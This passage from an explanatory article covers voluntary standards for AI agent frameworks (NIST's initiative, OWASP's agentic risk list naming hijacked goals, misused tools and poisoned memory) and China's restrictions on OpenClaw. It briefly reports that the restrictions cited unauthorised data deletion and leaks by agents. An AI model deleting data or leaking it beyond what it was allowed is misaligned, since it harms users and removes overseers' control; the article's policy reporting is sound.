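Standards bodies could give maintainers a common minimum to meet. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to develop voluntary standards with industry. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web flaws, published a top ten of risks for agentic applications in December 2025, including hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. Liu and colleagues have already based some of ClawKeeper's checks and test categories on OWASP's work on agents. But a list of risks doesn't set a pass mark, and maintainers are free to ignore both projects.

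In March 2026, China imposed binding restrictions on the use of OpenClaw, but only at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. The government cited unauthorised deletion of data, leaks and excessive energy use. The restrictions don't require OpenClaw's maintainers to change anything. Meanwhile, local governments in several Chinese technology and manufacturing centres announced support for companies that build on it.
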